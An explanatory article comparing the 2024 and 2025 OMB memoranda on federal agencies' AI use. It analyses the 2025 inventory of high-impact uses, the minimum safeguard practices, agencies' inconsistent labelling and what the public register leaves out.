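The US government publishes a register of its agencies' AI uses. Each entry describes one use and, if the agency considers it risky enough, the safeguards around it. Agencies have to list even the uses they judge harmless, so outsiders can question that judgement. A New York employer, by contrast, can decide privately that the bias audit law doesn't cover its software.

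The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The Biden administration's rules were in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced them with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21.

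### How a use becomes high-impact

Under the 2025 memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use meet this test, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police and decisions on federal loans. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. In 2024, the chief AI officer had to make that decision personally, base it on a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days.

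An agency must apply seven minimum practices to a high-impact use:

- test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe
- offer human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
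- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. But the chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use after determining in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

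The 2024 memorandum required agencies to comply by 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year. OMB granted extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024, Reflecting Expanding Adoption*. The new memorandum gave every agency until 3 April 2026.

### The same risk under two policies

Suppose an agency uses AI to decide applications for a federal loan. Both memoranda cover this use, but they require different measures:

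| Measure | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required | Not specified |
| Reducing disparities | Required for unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and loss of equity | "Appropriate mitigations"; the impact assessment must describe any planned against harms such as unlawful discrimination |
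| Monitoring | Specifically for discrimination | For harmful effects, including possible breaches of civil rights law |
| Telling rejected applicants that AI was used | Required | Not required |
| Letting applicants choose a human decision | Required where practicable | Not required outside pilots |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |

The 2024 rules required agencies to look for differences between groups, such as an AI wrongly rejecting 4% of eligible applicants from one group and 8% from another, and to address any that were harmful, even if they were legal. The 2025 rules allowed agencies to test an AI's overall accuracy without calculating each group's rate.

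Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, note that the later memorandum no longer contains the words "equity" and "bias". They argue that limiting the concern to unlawful discrimination matters more because President Trump, in a separate executive order, rejected disparate impact as a theory of discrimination. Disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another, which is how AI usually discriminates. Friedler contributed to the first memorandum and so has a stake in the comparison, but the paper puts more weight on what survived, including most of the minimum practices and the duty to stop using AI that does not comply.

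The risk to the loan applicants is the same under both policies. An agency that stopped comparing groups in 2025 could still report carrying out every required practice, so a rise in reported compliance would not necessarily mean that applicants were better protected.

### What agencies reported for 2025

The latest inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies labelled 445, or 12.3%, as high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69% growth since 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 105%, because it uses an earlier, lower total for 2024.

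Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, but the agency told the news site FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much and that the count now included research and development (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the total would still have risen by about 1,000.

OMB has not published a summary of the safeguards, but AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* sorts the agencies' answers from OMB's data file into a few standard categories. The percentages below are calculated from its counts. The first four columns show shares of all 445 high-impact uses, and the last column shows shares of the 127 or 128 uses with an answer.

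| Practice | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank | Established, among uses with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 (10%) | 82 (18%) | – | 318 (71%) | 35% |
| Impact assessment | 37 (8%) | 91 (20%) | – | 317 (71%) | 29% |
| Independent review | 37 (8%) | 90 (20%) | – | 318 (71%) | 29% |
| Monitoring | 40 (9%) | 87 (20%) | – | 318 (71%) | 31% |
| Operator training | 45 (10%) | 82 (18%) | – | 318 (71%) | 35% |
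| Fail-safe | 37 (8%) | 81 (18%) | 10 (2%) | 317 (71%) | 29% |
| Appeal | 16 (4%) | 78 (18%) | 34 (8%) | 317 (71%) | 13% |
| Feedback from users and the public | 47 (11%) | 81 (18%) | – | 317 (71%) | 37% |

The inventory has no field for waivers, so the share of practices waived cannot be calculated from it. Agencies had to post summaries of their waivers separately on their own websites.

Agencies did not have to fill in the risk fields for many of these uses, although AI Analytics treats the blanks as failures to report on an obligation. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires those fields only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) labelled 215 uses high-impact, but MeriTalk reports that only 138 of all its uses were deployed. The VA therefore did not have to answer for at least 77 of the 215, and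 these alone could explain about a quarter of the blanks.

Brookings provides a better test because it counts only deployed uses. It found that more than 85% of the high-impact ones lacked at least one piece of required information, but this figure does not show how much was missing from each entry.

Agencies marked pre-deployment testing as "in progress" for 82 uses. If these uses were in the risk fields because they were already deployed, agencies were relying on AI that they had not finished testing, which was allowed until the April deadline.

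Only 16 of the 445 uses had an established appeal process, and 78 had one in progress. These figures are low partly because of how the category is defined. AI Analytics describes all 445 uses as affecting people's rights, but the category also includes safety equipment and infrastructure, where there may be no individual decision to appeal. Some agencies answered that the law precludes an appeal.

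### After the April deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the AI risk management deadline. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice were among those behind. The two departments account for 169 high-impact uses, or 38% of the total. FedScoop also reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs, NASA, the State Department and several others had met the requirements, and that some agencies had reclassified uses.

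The table may understate VA's current safeguards if OMB's file predates VA's latest answers, and VA accounts for 48% of high-impact uses. Agencies can revise their inventories at any time. For example, EPA first published its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) in February and posted new versions in April and May. Anyone who compares agencies needs to record which versions they used.

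### One use and its entry

VA's Care Assessment Needs score sorts patients by risk, using logistic regression models that combine a patient's characteristics into a probability. Friedler and Selbst use it as an example of a simple system with a high impact. Neither memorandum exempts a system for being simple, and OMB presumes that assessing patients' risk is high-impact.

The inventory form has 23 general fields. They cover what problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces, who built it, what data it learned from and whether it uses personal information. For a deployed high-impact use, the agency fills in nine more fields. Eight correspond to the practices in the table, and in the ninth the agency describes the potential impacts and how it identified them.

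The answers to that ninth question can be vague. Air Force Times reports that in several health care entries, VA warns that uncorrected inaccurate outputs could have "downstream clinical or operational impacts" and adds that staff receive training and oversight. That wording would fit almost any medical software, and a more useful entry for a risk score would include, for example, that a patient with a wrongly low score might miss a follow-up call, and how often this happens.

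The form also has a field for the demographic variables the model uses as inputs. A reader could learn from it that a score uses age or sex, but not whether the score is less accurate for women than for men. An agency could make its entry look better by removing a variable, but this would not necessarily make the score fairer, as Meta's experience with ad targeting suggests.

An entry for a use not yet deployed contains even less. VA plans to add a clinical AI agent to its electronic health records to reduce the time staff spend on paperwork, according to Nextgov's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). VA does not have to complete any of the risk fields until it deploys the agent, although outside criticism could most easily influence the design before then.

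Adoption rates for red teaming, adversarial defences, bias mitigation and uncertainty quantification cannot be calculated from the register, because it has no field for any of them. "Testing" could mean a thorough red-team exercise or a quick accuracy check, and a "fail-safe" could be a confidence threshold or an off switch. The 2024 memorandum instructed agencies to defend AI against attacks designed to target it, and encouraged them to ask suppliers of generative AI for red-team results. The 2025 memorandum mentions manipulation by attackers as a risk but prescribes neither measure.

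### Different agencies, different labels

VA labelled 59% of its 367 uses high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) labelled two of its 447. Part of the difference comes from the agencies' work, because VA runs hospitals and HHS does more research, regulation and funding. Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) also reports that VA said many of the uses in its 2024 inventory were medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. But two is a very low number for a department whose health programmes affect millions of people.

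Agencies placed another 110 uses in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact but decided that they were not, about one for every four they labelled high-impact. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were labelled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight other uses were not flagged in 2024 but were labelled high-impact in 2025.

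In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this definition is extremely narrow. Friedler said the definition could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and that it would be easier to ask whether AI plays any part in the decision.

Their criticism is sound, although the phrase is not new, since the 2024 memorandum also told agencies to consider whether the output was a principal basis for a decision. It is hard to apply when a person makes the final choice. For example, one of the downgraded uses helps FBI field offices triage threats. An agent may decide what to do about each threat, but if the software ranks a serious one last, the agent may read it too late.

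Friedler's broader test would cover many more uses, including some where AI plays only a trivial part, and agencies would have to spend time assessing them. A compromise would be to keep the current test but require agencies to publish their evidence for each of the 110 exceptions, including what happens when the AI is wrong.

### Uses that the register leaves out

The Department of Defense does not have to publish an inventory, although the minimum practices apply to its AI outside national security systems. The intelligence agencies are exempt from both requirements. Most basic and applied research is also excluded. Brookings notes that the inventories do not cover AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed.

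Agencies can report 20 common uses of AI, such as drafting documents, writing code and sorting email, collectively unless a particular use is high-impact. This saves a lot of paperwork, but the list includes managing the security of information systems, where a successful attack on the AI could do serious damage.

An agency can withhold details if the law protects them, but not to avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics counts 24 withheld entries. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, the Department of Justice acknowledges that its inventory is incomplete because of legal limits on sharing information. The inventory lists nine high-impact uses at the FBI, including facial recognition, but readers cannot tell how many similar uses are missing.

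The register also has no field for the number of people affected, so a tool that a single clinic uses counts as much as one that screens every applicant for a national benefit.

### No proof that a practice worked

An agency can answer most of the risk questions by choosing from a list. It does not have to report the date of a test, the error rate or any changes it made as a result. The independent reviewer works for the same agency. New York's law, by contrast, requires an outside auditor and published ratios, but it covers only bias.

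VA says that it requires an impact assessment and a risk mitigation plan before any high-impact system goes into use, and that it monitors deployed systems continuously. Readers have less evidence for these claims than they had a year earlier. Friedler told FedScoop that VA's 2024 entries explained in more detail how it protected veterans, and that losing this detail left her much less confident in the care taken. She accepted that VA might be taking the same care without publishing the details.

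The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. Its 2025 report on generative AI compares selected agencies' inventories for 2023 and 2024 and describes the benefits and challenges those agencies reported. In testimony on VA's use of AI, GAO summarised an earlier report and its own list of good practices. Neither document replaces checking whether a safeguard marked "established" exists and works.

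Federal agencies report completed impact assessments for only 37 high-impact uses, so GAO or the agencies' own inspectors general could read all of them, request the underlying test results and publish how many assessments those results support. The New York State Comptroller's re-examination of posted bias audits was a similarly small check.
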